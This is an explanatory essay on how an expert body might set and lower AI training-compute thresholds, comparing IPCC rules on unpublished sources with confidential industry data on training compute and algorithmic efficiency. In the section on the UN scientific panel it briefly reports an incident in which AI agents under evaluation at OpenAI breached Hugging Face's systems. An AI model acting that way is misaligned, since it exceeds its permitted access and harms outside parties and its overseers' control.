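# Published Literature and Confidential Industry Data in Expert Review of AI Compute Thresholds

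## What a review of AI compute thresholds needs to know

A compute threshold is an amount of computing work above which a rule applies to the training of an AI model. The rule may range from a duty to notify a regulator to a ban. Some proposals for international control of AI would ban training above a threshold, then lower the threshold as developers find ways to train equally capable models with less computing. An expert body would advise governments on each reduction, roughly as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) advises them on climate science. But the IPCC works mainly from published literature, whereas the companies that train AI models keep the best evidence about training confidential.

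### Training compute and thresholds

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single calculation on decimal numbers. This total is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which engineers quote in operations per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an NVIDIA A100, a common chip rated at 312 trillion operations per second, which performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, 10^26 FLOP would take about 10,000 of these chips a year.

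Two thresholds recur in current law, 10^25 FLOP in the EU's AI Act and 10^26 FLOP in California's SB 53. Proposed bans vary more. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of how states could verify AI agreements, compares eight proposals. Four of them include figures, and their strict limits range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP.

Heim and Koessler defend training compute as a filter because it tracks capability reasonably well, a developer can estimate it before training starts, and the company that supplies the chips can verify it without exposing trade secrets. But they also call it a crude proxy for risk, and want it used mainly to identify models that regulators should examine more closely. A ban relies far more heavily on the same number. A filter set too low gives some developers needless paperwork, while a ban set too low prevents harmless models from being built and one set too high leaves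 dangerous models legal.

### Why a fixed threshold covers less over time

Algorithmic efficiency describes how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. The research group Epoch AI, in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, explains it with a graph of capability against training compute. An innovation such as better filtering of the training data shifts the curve to the left by some factor. The developer can then reach the old capability with less compute, or a higher capability with the same compute. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that cheaper chips are different, because they let a developer buy more FLOP per dollar but don't change how many FLOP a model needs.

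Suppose governments set the limit at 10^26 FLOP because they judge the models above it dangerous. If efficiency triples each year, then after two years a developer can legally build one of those models with a ninth of the compute. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) concludes that in such a case the threshold "must be lowered". He adds that small, uninspected chip clusters eventually become sufficient to build these models too.

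The 10^26 FLOP threshold is already somewhat dated. On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. According to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he also said that relying on this threshold alone had left an incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, outside regulation. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOP since June.

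A fixed compute threshold can apply to more models every year and still fail, because efficiency gains make the models below it more capable. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that the number of models above 10^25 and above 10^26 FLOP will grow through 2028, but its forecast does not cover the models below those thresholds.

There are also reasons to raise a threshold, and Heim and Koessler mention two. Experience may show that the models it covers pose little risk, and as training gets cheaper, the rule begins to burden smaller developers and costs more to supervise. Governments would have to weigh those reasons themselves, but an expert body could hope to settle the rate of efficiency gain, which is a question of fact.

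### A threshold that falls with efficiency

The simplest falling threshold follows the formula

T(t) = T0 / g^t

where T0 is the threshold at the start, t is the number of years since then, and g is the efficiency factor, the number by which one divides the compute needed for a fixed capability each year. If g is 3, a model that takes 9 units of compute today takes 3 next year and 1 the year after. As long as g is right, the threshold stays at the same level of capability. With T0 = 10^26 FLOP the formula gives these limits:

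| Efficiency factor g | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 6 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| 10 | 10^25 | 10^24 | 10^23 |

The disagreement compounds over time, because the ratio between two candidate limits is the ratio of their g values raised to the power t. With g values of 3 and 10, the limits differ by a factor of a little over 3 after one year, about 11 after two, and 37 after three.

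All of these values are in line with published estimates. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of about 3 or 4 a year, and Barnett cites a range from 3 to 60. At g = 60, a limit of 10^26 would drop to 2.8 × 10^22 in two years. Sixteen H100 chips, a newer NVIDIA model, could do that much computation in about three weeks, according to a figure in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

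Setting the factor too low causes different harm from setting it too high. If the true factor is 10 and the review adopts 3, then after two years developers may legally use eleven times the compute they need to build the kind of model the ban was supposed to stop. If the true factor is 3 and the review adopts 10, the ban will by then cover models that would have taken only 9 × 10^24 FLOP at the outset, far weaker than anything governments agreed to prohibit.

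The formula also assumes that g holds steady, which is doubtful. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, looked at figures OpenAI published for 13 of its models. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which it learns from rewards for good answers. OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Loss is a different quantity from g, and bigger training runs lower it too, but a factor fitted to the earlier years could easily be out of date. A yearly review could instead divide last year's threshold by this year's estimate of g, but one bad estimate would then carry over into every later threshold until somebody corrected it.

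A low starting threshold provides a buffer against algorithmic progress, but how long the buffer lasts also depends on g. A tenfold margin lasts one year if g is 10 and about two if g is 3. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* gives such a buffer as one reason for setting its ban at 10^24 FLOP, slightly below what models near the state of the art used in August 2025.

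No international body yet has the task of estimating g or recommending a threshold. The nearest candidate is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly established in August 2025. Its first thematic brief, which the UN announced in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), was about the Hugging Face incident, in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached Hugging Face's systems. The panel's preliminary report in July covered seven domains, from AI science to human rights and governance. Xinhua's list of these domains in *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) does not include threshold-setting.

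### The evidence and who holds it

The most basic fact a reviewer needs is the training compute of each large run. The developer has the figure, and whoever supplied the chips can check it. IT之家 notes that labs usually keep it secret for competitive reasons, so the public has only outside estimates and occasional company statements. McCandlish's statement put a ceiling on the training compute of most of Anthropic's 2026 models but gave no exact figures.

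A compute total alone would not be enough, because there is no standard way to count. Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining, the large first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The AI Act also counts later stages and the generation of synthetic training data. An essay by writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind describes other work that the rules tend to leave out, such as training a large "teacher" model whose outputs a smaller model learns to imitate. Compute outside pretraining can be large. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating synthetic data took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining. Two developers could report the same total but count different things, so a reviewer also needs to know what each total includes and how it was calculated.

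Estimating g requires evidence of efficiency gains at a fixed capability. The most direct evidence is a pair of scaling curves, which are a developer's measurements of how model performance varies with training compute, one for an old set of algorithms and one for a new set. The horizontal distance between the curves is the gain. Developers have these curves for their current algorithms but seldom publish them. Outsiders infer g from models already on the market, so errors in their training compute figures cause errors in g. The averaging method also affects the estimate. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates g at about 60 using a weighted mean across capability levels and 16 using the median. Over two years, that choice alone would change the limit by a factor of 14.

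A review also needs to know what share of training compute goes to reinforcement learning. When Heim and Koessler wrote, fine-tuning and similar later stages usually took about 1% as much compute as pretraining, and they could reasonably ignore it. According to Epoch AI's essay, compute for reinforcement learning aimed at reasoning had been growing about tenfold every three to five months and could soon make up most of the total. It also seems to yield more capability per operation. OpenAI's o1-high probably needed less than 10% on top of the pretraining compute of GPT-4o, its likely base, and its score on a benchmark of hard science questions rose from 48% to 77%, though some of that gain came from letting the model think for longer before it answered. If the mix shifts this quickly, a single g for all training compute may not exist, and Epoch AI doubts that simple threshold updates would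 suffice. Only the developers know the split for their own models. Anthropic has proposed that labs publish how they allocate compute, and gives a snapshot of its own allocation in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

Reviewers would also want results from unreleased models. A developer may run a model internally for months before releasing it, and an estimate based on released models lags by that much. At g = 10, a six-month lag misses a further threefold gain. Here too developers hold nearly all the data, although more has recently become public. The loss charts that OpenAI and Anthropic published in November and December 2026 include one unreleased model from OpenAI and three from Anthropic, as the Chinese outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). "Labs rarely share this kind of data," Anthropic's chief science officer,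 Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He also cautioned that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning.

### Published, grey and confidential evidence

Expert bodies sort their sources by how open they are. Peer-reviewed literature has passed review by other researchers before publication. Grey literature consists of reports from governments, companies and institutes that anyone can obtain but that have not been through such review. Confidential evidence is information its owner will show only to chosen people, with limits on what they may repeat.

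Much of the public evidence on training compute and efficiency comes from grey literature, such as company posts, preprints and research institutes' websites. Outsiders can't verify some of this evidence. OpenAI's loss figures are public, for example, but OpenAI measured them on text from its own codebase, so nobody outside the company can repeat the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that labs prepare their text and data differently, so their loss figures are hard to compare. A review that admitted only published sources could cite such figures and still be relying on a company's word.

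Confidential drafts differ from confidential evidence. The IPCC asks reviewers not to circulate its drafts, then publishes them with the reviewers' comments once the report is finished. Confidential evidence remains confidential after the report comes out, so readers can't examine the data behind its conclusions.

### The dilemma

A review that leaves out private evidence may arrive at the wrong number. McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute behind Anthropic's models. At least one careful estimator, Vladimir Nesov, agreed that his own estimates had been too high. He had put the initial training of the company's Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. In a discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, he revised his assumptions in light of the new ceiling. A few-fold error in training compute is large enough to matter for any estimate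 of g.

A review that uses private evidence may produce a more accurate estimate, but outsiders can't check it. The evaluation group METR had this problem when it assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). The problem would be worse with a binding limit, because the limit would restrain the same companies that supply the evidence. A developer that wanted a looser limit would gain from a low estimate of g, and a government whose developers stood to lose from a high estimate would have good reason to demand the data.

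Publishing everything also carries a risk. Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If full disclosure taught rival developers to train more efficiently, the review itself would raise g, and the threshold would have to fall faster.

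## The IPCC's rules on published and unpublished sources

The IPCC is a panel of governments (194 in 2010) that commissions reports from volunteer scientists. Working Group I covers the physical climate, Working Group II the impacts of climate change and Working Group III ways to limit it. The scientists assess what others have written and do no new research for the reports. Annex 2 of Appendix A to the Principles Governing IPCC Work sets out the rules for this assessment. The IPCC (2013) last amended Appendix A in October 2013, and a workshop report that the IPCC (2026) published in June still treats the annex as current procedure.

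### What Annex 2 allows

Authors should give priority to peer-reviewed literature "if available". They may also use other sources, including conference proceedings and reports from governments, industry and research institutions, but have an extra responsibility to check the quality and validity of these. Newspapers and magazines are generally not valid sources of scientific information. Authors may not use blogs, social media, broadcasts or personal communications of scientific results, such as a researcher's email to an author about a finding.

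A compute review that used the same list would exclude some useful material, probably including the LessWrong discussion in which Nesov revised his estimate of Anthropic's training compute. A post on a developer's website is harder to classify because it is both an industry report and a blog post.

A separate rule covers access to any source that is "not publicly or commercially available". Authors must send a copy and a full reference to their working group's Technical Support Unit, the staff that administers the report. The working group's co-chairs must then give the source to any reviewer who asks for it during the review. After publication, the IPCC Secretariat keeps the copy so that people investigating an alleged error can consult it.

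The word "commercially" means that data anyone can buy count as available. Authors could cite an expensive market database without filing a copy, even though some reviewers could not afford it. Cost is a problem for authors too. In the draft report of its 63rd session, the IPCC (2026) mentions efforts to widen access to scientific literature for authors from developing countries.

The main text of Appendix A allows unpublished material if it "is available to experts and reviewers" and the authors can fully justify including it. An unpublished company document can therefore serve as evidence in an IPCC report, but only if reviewers are allowed to see it.

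### How much of the literature is not peer-reviewed

In 2010 the UN and the IPCC asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to review the IPCC's procedures. The council's *Climate change assessments* cites an analysis by Bjurström and Polk of the 14,000 references in the 2001 Third Assessment Report. Peer-reviewed journal articles made up 84% of the references in Working Group I, 59% in Working Group II and 36% in Working Group III. A guest post on Roger Pielke Jr.'s Blog (2010) described the IPCC's supposed reliance on peer-reviewed articles as "false for working group 3".

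These figures are old, and sources outside the journals are not necessarily poor. The Council's examples for Working Group III are company reports, industry journals and information from the International Energy Agency. This group's task is also the most similar to a compute review, since it has to find out what companies can do with their technology and how quickly that is changing. Some people who answered the Council's questionnaire wanted the IPCC to use only peer-reviewed literature. The Council disagreed, because authors would then have to ignore valuable information. Many respondents also considered proprietary data, press releases and reports from advocacy groups inappropriate.

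### The Himalayan glacier error

The IPCC's best-known mistake came from a grey source that anyone could read. In its 2007 report, Working Group II wrote that the Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035, "and perhaps sooner", if the Earth kept warming at the current rate. It cited a 2005 report by the conservation group WWF.

*Tracking the Source of Glacier Misinformation* (Cogley, Kargel and colleagues, 2010) traced the citations and found that WWF had relied on a 1999 *New Scientist* news story about an unpublished study by the glaciologist Syed Hasnain. The study gave no date for the glaciers' disappearance. According to Inter Press Service, the date apparently came from a telephone interview that the magazine's writer, Fred Pearce, did with Hasnain.

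The chapter's next sentence predicted that the glaciers would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by 2035, although Himalayan glaciers cover only about 33,000. Cogley and colleagues think this was a miscopied version of a 1996 forecast for all the world's glaciers, which gave the year as 2350. To disappear by 2035, the Himalayan glaciers would have had to lose ice 25 times faster than they did between 1960 and 1999.

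Six experts read the section in the first draft, and none of them criticised it. On the second draft, one reviewer pointed out that the glaciers could not both vanish and cover 100,000 square kilometres. Another, Hayley Fowler of Newcastle University, doubted that the claim held for the large glaciers of the Karakoram, in the west, and named papers the authors should read. The authors changed nothing. In notes reproduced by the InterAcademy Council, they admit that they missed the comment about area and write that they could not obtain Fowler's references. When India's government saw the draft summary for policymakers, it called the conclusion "very drastic" and wanted it either supported with a reference or deleted. The authors cut back the summary but left the claim in the chapter.

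The claim about Himalayan glaciers began to lose credibility in November 2009, when the journal *Science* reported on an Indian government paper that found no sign of a Himalayan meltdown. RealClimate's *The IPCC is not infallible (shock!)* (2010), a post by climate scientists, credits John Nielsen-Gammon with setting out the error in a December 2009 blog post. *UN Climate Chief Admits Mistake on Himalayan Glaciers Warning* (Leake and Hastings, 2010) reported that Pearce himself had drawn attention to the IPCC's reliance on his old interview. On 20 January 2010 the leaders of the IPCC (2010) conceded that the paragraph rested on "poorly substantiated estimates" and that its authors had not applied the panel's standards properly.

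Cogley and colleagues thought that respect for peer review would have prevented the errors. The Council also blamed the handling of reviewers' comments. The authors had not considered them carefully, and the Review Editors had not insisted that they do so, although that is the editors' job. All the reviewers could have read the WWF report, but access to it alone did not prevent the errors.

Access to the sources made it possible to find the error afterwards. Outsiders could read the WWF report and the magazine story, and Cogley and colleagues could even give a web address for the unpublished study. The Council could work out what had gone wrong in the review because the IPCC had kept every comment and reply. If WWF had relied on a confidential company report, outsiders could not have traced the claim past the WWF report.

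### What the Panel changed in 2011

The InterAcademy Council considered the IPCC's rules on unpublished sources adequate but found that authors did not always follow them. Authors were supposed to flag unpublished sources in the reference list, but the Council found few flagged in the Fourth Assessment Report. It recommended that the IPCC enforce its rules more strongly, give clearer guidance on judging these sources, list unacceptable types and ensure that sources are properly flagged. Scientific American reported that Harold Shapiro, who chaired the review, repeated the point about flagging at the press conference. The Council also wanted Review Editors to use their authority more fully, and governments to comment on summaries in writing before meeting to approve them.

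The Panel agreed to the recommendation on sources in October 2010 and endorsed guidance for authors, an early version of which appears in the IPCC's *Notes on the Informal Task Group on Procedures* (2010). Under the guidance, authors should ask who produced a grey source and why, how the research was funded, whether anybody reviewed it, whether other evidence agrees with it, and why it did not appear in a peer-reviewed journal. In May 2011 the IPCC (2011) replaced all of Annex 2 and adopted a protocol for correcting errors.

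The Secretariat presented the text of the 2003 annex to the Panel in the IPCC's *Procedures for Approving Methodology Reports* (2003). That text differs from the current annex in several ways.

| | 2003 annex | Current annex |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for allowing unpublished sources | Much information about private-sector practice is unpublished | Other sources "provide crucial information" |
| Sources that authors must file | Every unpublished source | Sources not publicly or commercially available |
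| Details that authors must supply | Title, authors, people to contact, and whether the underlying data are public | Full reference |
| Unacceptable sources | No list | Blogs, social media, broadcasts and personal communications |
| Reviewers' access to filed sources | On request | On request |
| Label in the reference list | A statement that the source is not published | None |

Oddly, the new annex has no flagging rule (last row), although the Council had asked for better flagging and the Panel had agreed. Authors must list all their sources in the reference section, but they need not mark the unpublished ones. The Panel did not explain the omission in its decision. Many of the Council's respondents also wanted a rule against proprietary data, but the annex has none, so authors can use a company's figures if the company lets reviewers see them.

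Governments may reopen these rules. Nineteen delegations submitted views for a review of the IPCC's principles, and the IPCC (2026) grouped some of those views under "Assessment of Literature". In March 2026 the Panel postponed the review to future sessions, according to EnviroNews Nigeria's *IPCC wraps up 64th plenary session in Bangkok*.

### A developer's memo under these rules

Suppose an international body adopted the IPCC's procedures to advise on compute thresholds, and an AI developer sent one of the body's authors a confidential memo. According to the memo, the developer's newest algorithms need only a sixth of the training compute that last year's needed for the same performance. The memo includes the two scaling curves behind that figure and notes on what the engineers changed. If the authors had been about to recommend an annual efficiency factor of 3, switching to 6 would cut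 the limit after two years to a quarter of what they had planned.

If the developer's chief scientist had emailed the figure, the author team could not use it, because it would be a personal communication. A formal memo could qualify as an industry report. The authors would have to check it, bearing in mind that the developer has a stake in the result, and they could compare the curves with other evidence. The developer might accept this if it trusted a handful of authors. But they would also have to send a copy to the Technical Support Unit, and any reviewer could then ask for it, so a cautious developer would refuse.

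Many people could ask to see unpublished sources. Since 2011, the IPCC's formal policy has been to invite as wide a group of expert reviewers as possible (IPCC, 2011), and Edwards, in *Peer Review*, describes the process as steadily more inclusive. Reviewers register themselves and declare their own expertise. The IPCC generally accepts them unless they fail to show relevant qualifications, according to a guide from the InterAcademy Partnership (2025). An engineer at a rival AI company would easily qualify.

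For the 2018 review of its report on land, the IPCC let reviewers request unpublished literature through an online form, only for use in the review, and told them not to cite, quote or distribute it. Such terms might keep the memo out of the press, but the rival's engineer would still know how the developer had saved five-sixths of its compute. That would be the developer's best reason to refuse to share the memo.

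The reviewers would have good reason to insist, though. In its guidance for the current assessment, the IPCC (2026) asks them to check whether the authors' statements of confidence match the evidence. They could hardly do that for the sixfold gain without seeing the curves.

The developer would also have to decide early, because the IPCC eventually publishes its drafts. A figure that authors quoted in a draft and later deleted would still become public.

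The second draft goes to the experts and every member government for review. Each government collects comments from several departments and ministries, and some have passed drafts to national experts and other interested parties. Government reviewers could also request the memo. The developer would refuse again, and its home government might support the refusal if it saw the algorithms as a national advantage.

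**Approval of the summary.** Delegates then go through the Summary for Policymakers line by line. Some would want to know where the sentence about the sixfold gain came from. Lead authors can reject wording that conflicts with the underlying report, but they couldn't defend this sentence by showing a memo they had promised to keep secret. The rules do not require anyone to hand out sources at this session, so the developer would have no demand to refuse, but the sentence might well be cut.

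After publication, the Secretariat would archive the memo so that people could check disputed claims. A developer might tolerate a locked archive more readily than an open review. But if the chapter's authors denied an error, the dispute could go to a committee of at least three experts who had no part in writing the chapter, and they would need the memo. The developer would have to agree in advance to readers it could not choose, and it would probably refuse that as well.

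The time limits for such a dispute add up to eight months, and an efficiency factor of 6 implies a further threefold gain in that time. The IPCC also corrects only mistakes that authors could have avoided with the information they had at the time, so if efficiency gains sped up after the report, the body would need a new assessment.

There is a way around most of these refusals, because the access rule covers the document that authors cite but not the data behind it. The developer could write a second memo containing the figure of one-sixth and a sentence about the method, and let anyone read it. Reviewers would then see everything the authors had seen, but that would be very little. The 2003 annex would at least have required the authors to report whether the underlying data were public. Now the only safeguard is their own judgement of whether the memo is good enough to use. IPCC authors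 have faced a similar choice in a special report that drew on fluorocarbon makers' sales data.

### Arguments for and against the access rule

Open access helps people find mistakes. The developer might have measured its two curves on different test data, or left the compute for synthetic training data out of one of the totals. An author could easily miss either mistake, and a reviewer who had only the final figure could not catch it.

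The IPCC's glacier claim stood from 2007 until January 2010. In that time, a body that lowered its compute threshold every year might have lowered it twice because of a wrong number. It would need reviewers to check the important sources before the report came out, because outsiders might find an error too late. The IPCC's process failed at this step.

The IPCC's rules also give governments equal access to the evidence. They all approve the same summary, and they can all ask for the same unpublished sources. If only the developer's home government had seen the memo, the others would have to accept a binding limit on that government's word. This matters more for AI than for climate science because so few countries have leading developers. Reviews of national emissions inventories have special procedures for confidential data, but reviewers examine one country's figures at a time, whereas a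 compute threshold would bind every country.

One objection is delay. Unless the Panel decides otherwise, expert review takes at least six weeks, and normally eight, and government review takes at least eight. Together they take at least 14 weeks, not counting writing or revision. After the second draft, IPCC guidance bars authors from adding new information that would substantially change the conclusions. The IPCC's quicker format, the Technical Paper, may draw only on existing IPCC reports, so it could not use the memo. A compute review that closed its second draft at the end of 2025 would have missed the acceleration in OpenAI's pretraining loss that began early in 2026.

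Governments can delay the work for much longer. The IPCC appointed 664 authors for its Seventh Assessment Report in August 2025, but in March 2026 member governments still could not agree on its timeline, according to IISD's *Amid Financial Pressures, IPCC Unable to Find Common Ground on AR7 Timeline*. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin describes contentious debates at every session of the current cycle. The access rule causes little of this delay, since sending a reviewer a file takes hardly any time. A smaller body with a narrower question could keep the rule and work much faster.

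The more serious objection is that the rule keeps the review from drawing on what companies know privately. The IPCC acknowledged in the 2003 annex that information about private-sector practice often goes unpublished. It also faces calls to include Indigenous, local and practitioner knowledge (IPCC, 2025). The research institute IIED (2026) interviewed nine environmental assessment authors and found tensions between Indigenous knowledge and the IPCC's focus on peer-reviewed literature. A broader definition of legitimate evidence might help there, but it would not help much with AI developers, who choose to withhold their evidence.

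Developers can also choose what to release. A developer that wanted a loose limit could publish the curves that showed slow gains and withhold those that showed fast gains. The authors could then follow every rule in Annex 2 and still get an efficiency factor that was too low. Reviewers can ask for any source the authors cite, but the IPCC's procedures give nobody the power to make a company hand over the data it withheld.

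## Public estimates of training compute and the disclosures of late 2026

A compute review that used only published sources would have to rely on outsiders' estimates for most leading models. Outsiders can estimate training compute from the size of the model and its training data, or from the chips used to train it.

### Two ways to estimate training compute

The first method uses the formula

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

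where N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, the words and fragments of words in the training data. The 6 comes from counting operations. For each token, the model multiplies each parameter by another number and adds the product to a sum, which makes 2 operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about 4 more. A model with 200 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens therefore takes 6 × 2 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^13 = 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

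The second method is

training compute ≈ chips × speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of its rated speed that a chip achieves in practice. Utilisation is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. A developer that runs 50,000 chips, each rated at 10^15 FLOP per second, at 35% utilisation for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) would use about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP.

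The arithmetic is easy, but an outsider has to guess most of the inputs for a closed model. One wrong guess can move the estimate for either example across a legal threshold, such as the EU's 10^25 FLOP or California's 10^26.

| Input | First guess | Second guess | First estimate (FLOP) | Second estimate (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 200 billion | 80 billion | 2.4 × 10^25 | 9.6 × 10^24 |
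| Utilisation | 35% | 25% | 1.4 × 10^26 | 9.7 × 10^25 |
| Length of run | 90 days | 60 days | 1.4 × 10^26 | 9.1 × 10^25 |

All of the second guesses are plausible. Parameter counts are particularly easy to get wrong because many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters on each token. The formula should include only these active parameters, so if one parameter in eight is active, using the total overestimates training compute eightfold.

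Chip speed also depends on the number format. The H100 does roughly 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and chips of its generation do about twice as many on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit. If the developer in the example trained in 8-bit at the same utilisation, the total would be 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP.

### From a company's chips to a single model

Outsiders know a fair amount about how many chips the big developers have. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) explains how they estimate this. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025, which converts to about 1.7 million H100 equivalents under some assumptions about the mix of chips. Dividing the cloud spending reported in the press by plausible rental prices gives a similar number. The evidence on Anthropic is thinner, and includes an internal OpenAI memo that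 put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that Anthropic has at least a million H100 equivalents.

Outsiders can learn little about any one model from data centre figures, which don't show how many chips worked on a given run or for how long. At 35% utilisation, a million H100s could perform 10^26 FLOP in a little over three days, so Anthropic could have passed the threshold many times in 2026 or not at all.

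One shortcut is to assume that the largest training runs grow in step with a company's total computing power. This was reasonable for a while, because OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year through 2025 and the compute of leading training runs grew four- or fivefold. Epoch AI warns, however, that it has little data on closed models after early 2025. Spending has kept climbing since. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Applying the shortcut to those figures would have predicted very large training runs in 2026.

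### Anthropic's disclosure of 4 December

According to McCandlish's statement, most of the models Anthropic released in 2026 were in fact below 10^26 FLOP, many of them well below. Kaplan explained this in his article of 4 December by arguing, as 机器之心 reported, that better algorithms had driven most of the recent growth in capability, so the compute of a single run had become a poor guide to what a model could do. He thought a developer might even stay at the frontier without any run above 10^26 FLOP. Compute was still perhaps the most important resource in AI research, but much of it went into experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

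Informed outsiders can overestimate training compute, as Nesov did for the Opus 4 models. In the backslashN discussion, he gave the assumptions behind his old estimate of 3 × 10^26 FLOP and a new set that would fit Anthropic's statement. He had assumed about 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens per active parameter. With those values, the first formula gives 6 × 6.5 × 10^11 × 7.8 × 10^13, or 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP. His new guess is 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per active parameter, which gives 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

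Model size counts twice in this calculation, because a larger model is also trained on more tokens. Overestimating the parameter count by 44% and the token ratio by a factor of two produces a fourfold error. Nesov inferred both inputs, the size partly from what it would cost to run the model at a plausible profit margin, and the token ratio from ideas about the most efficient way to train. He chose the new values to fit Anthropic's ceiling, so they do not independently confirm it.

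The word "most" also does not identify which models fell below the line. Anthropic released small and medium-sized models in 2026 as well as its largest, Mythos and Fable, and it gave no figures for individual models, so reviewers would still not know the training compute of the ones they cared about most. Nesov thinks that Mythos and Fable could well have taken more than 10^26 FLOP, and probably Opus 5.5 too. McCandlish did say that some of the models below the line had pushed the frontier of capabilities, but he did not name them.

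Reviewers would also want to know what Anthropic's figure includes. According to backslashN, who started the discussion, Anthropic clarified on Twitter that it covers reinforcement learning and other later training. The clarification is useful, but IPCC authors could not cite it because Annex 2 excludes social media. It is also unclear how to count compute for models that share a base. Nesov suspects that both Anthropic and OpenAI keep training their existing base models and release the results as new versions. If so, a developer could count the compute used to train the shared base in every version's total or only in the first version's.

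McCandlish admitted that the disclosure weakened Anthropic's competitive position, IT之家 reported, but thought the issue had become too important for continued secrecy. He said Anthropic had called 10^26 FLOP a starting point when it supported California's SB 53. The company now recommends a lower threshold of 10^25, which he said might affect Anthropic more than most other developers because it believes it trains more efficiently. He could not be sure, as he had no access to their training data. Anthropic deserves some credit for candour in supporting a rule that may burden it more than its rivals, though a reputation for efficient training also benefits it commercially.

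How much the correction changes estimates of the efficiency factor g depends on which models' compute outsiders overestimated. Suppose they think a 2025 model took 10^26 FLOP and an equally capable 2026 model took 5 × 10^25, which puts g at 2. If they overestimated only the 2026 model, by a factor of four, g is 8. If they overestimated both fourfold, the errors cancel and g is still 2. Anthropic's statement covers only the models it released in 2026, so outsiders can't tell whether they also overestimated the earlier ones.

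### OpenAI's loss curve and METR's calculation

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist had published a different kind of evidence in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He wanted developers to adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss. He too acknowledged a drawback, since the figures give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands.

Researchers measure a model's loss on text that it has not trained on. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. The loss, which OpenAI calls log-perplexity, is the average negative logarithm of these probabilities. In natural logarithms, a model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

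The losses of OpenAI's models fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). 机器之心 gives 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased model from November. Most of the fall is recent; Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 differed little from GPT-5.2, released almost three years later.

Cotra, Denain and their colleague Tom Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the 13 models in their METR analysis, leaving out the unreleased one. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The second line covers only about nine months, so the ratio is uncertain. 机器之心 reports METR's range for it as roughly 4 to 10.

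The philosopher Toby Ord also worried that the curve's shape might be an artefact of the measurement method. Mowshowitz thinks this unlikely, but notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small. He adds that OpenAI changed its tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new one makes longer tokens and OpenAI did not correct for that, later models would have more to predict in each token. Their losses would then look too high, which would make the early part of the curve look too flat and METR's ratio too large.

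Even a perfectly measured loss curve would not yield g. METR plotted the losses against release dates, but reviewers would need them plotted against training compute. They would also need to know how much loss falls when compute rises and the algorithms stay the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten times more compute lowers OpenAI's loss by 0.1. A fall of 0.156 would then be equivalent to a 36-fold increase in compute. If OpenAI's actual training compute quadrupled over the year, better algorithms would account for the remaining factor of 9. But if ten times more compute lowers loss by 0.2, the same fall is equivalent to only a sixfold increase, and algorithms account for a factor of 1.5. Outsiders have to guess the right value, which OpenAI could read off its scaling curves.

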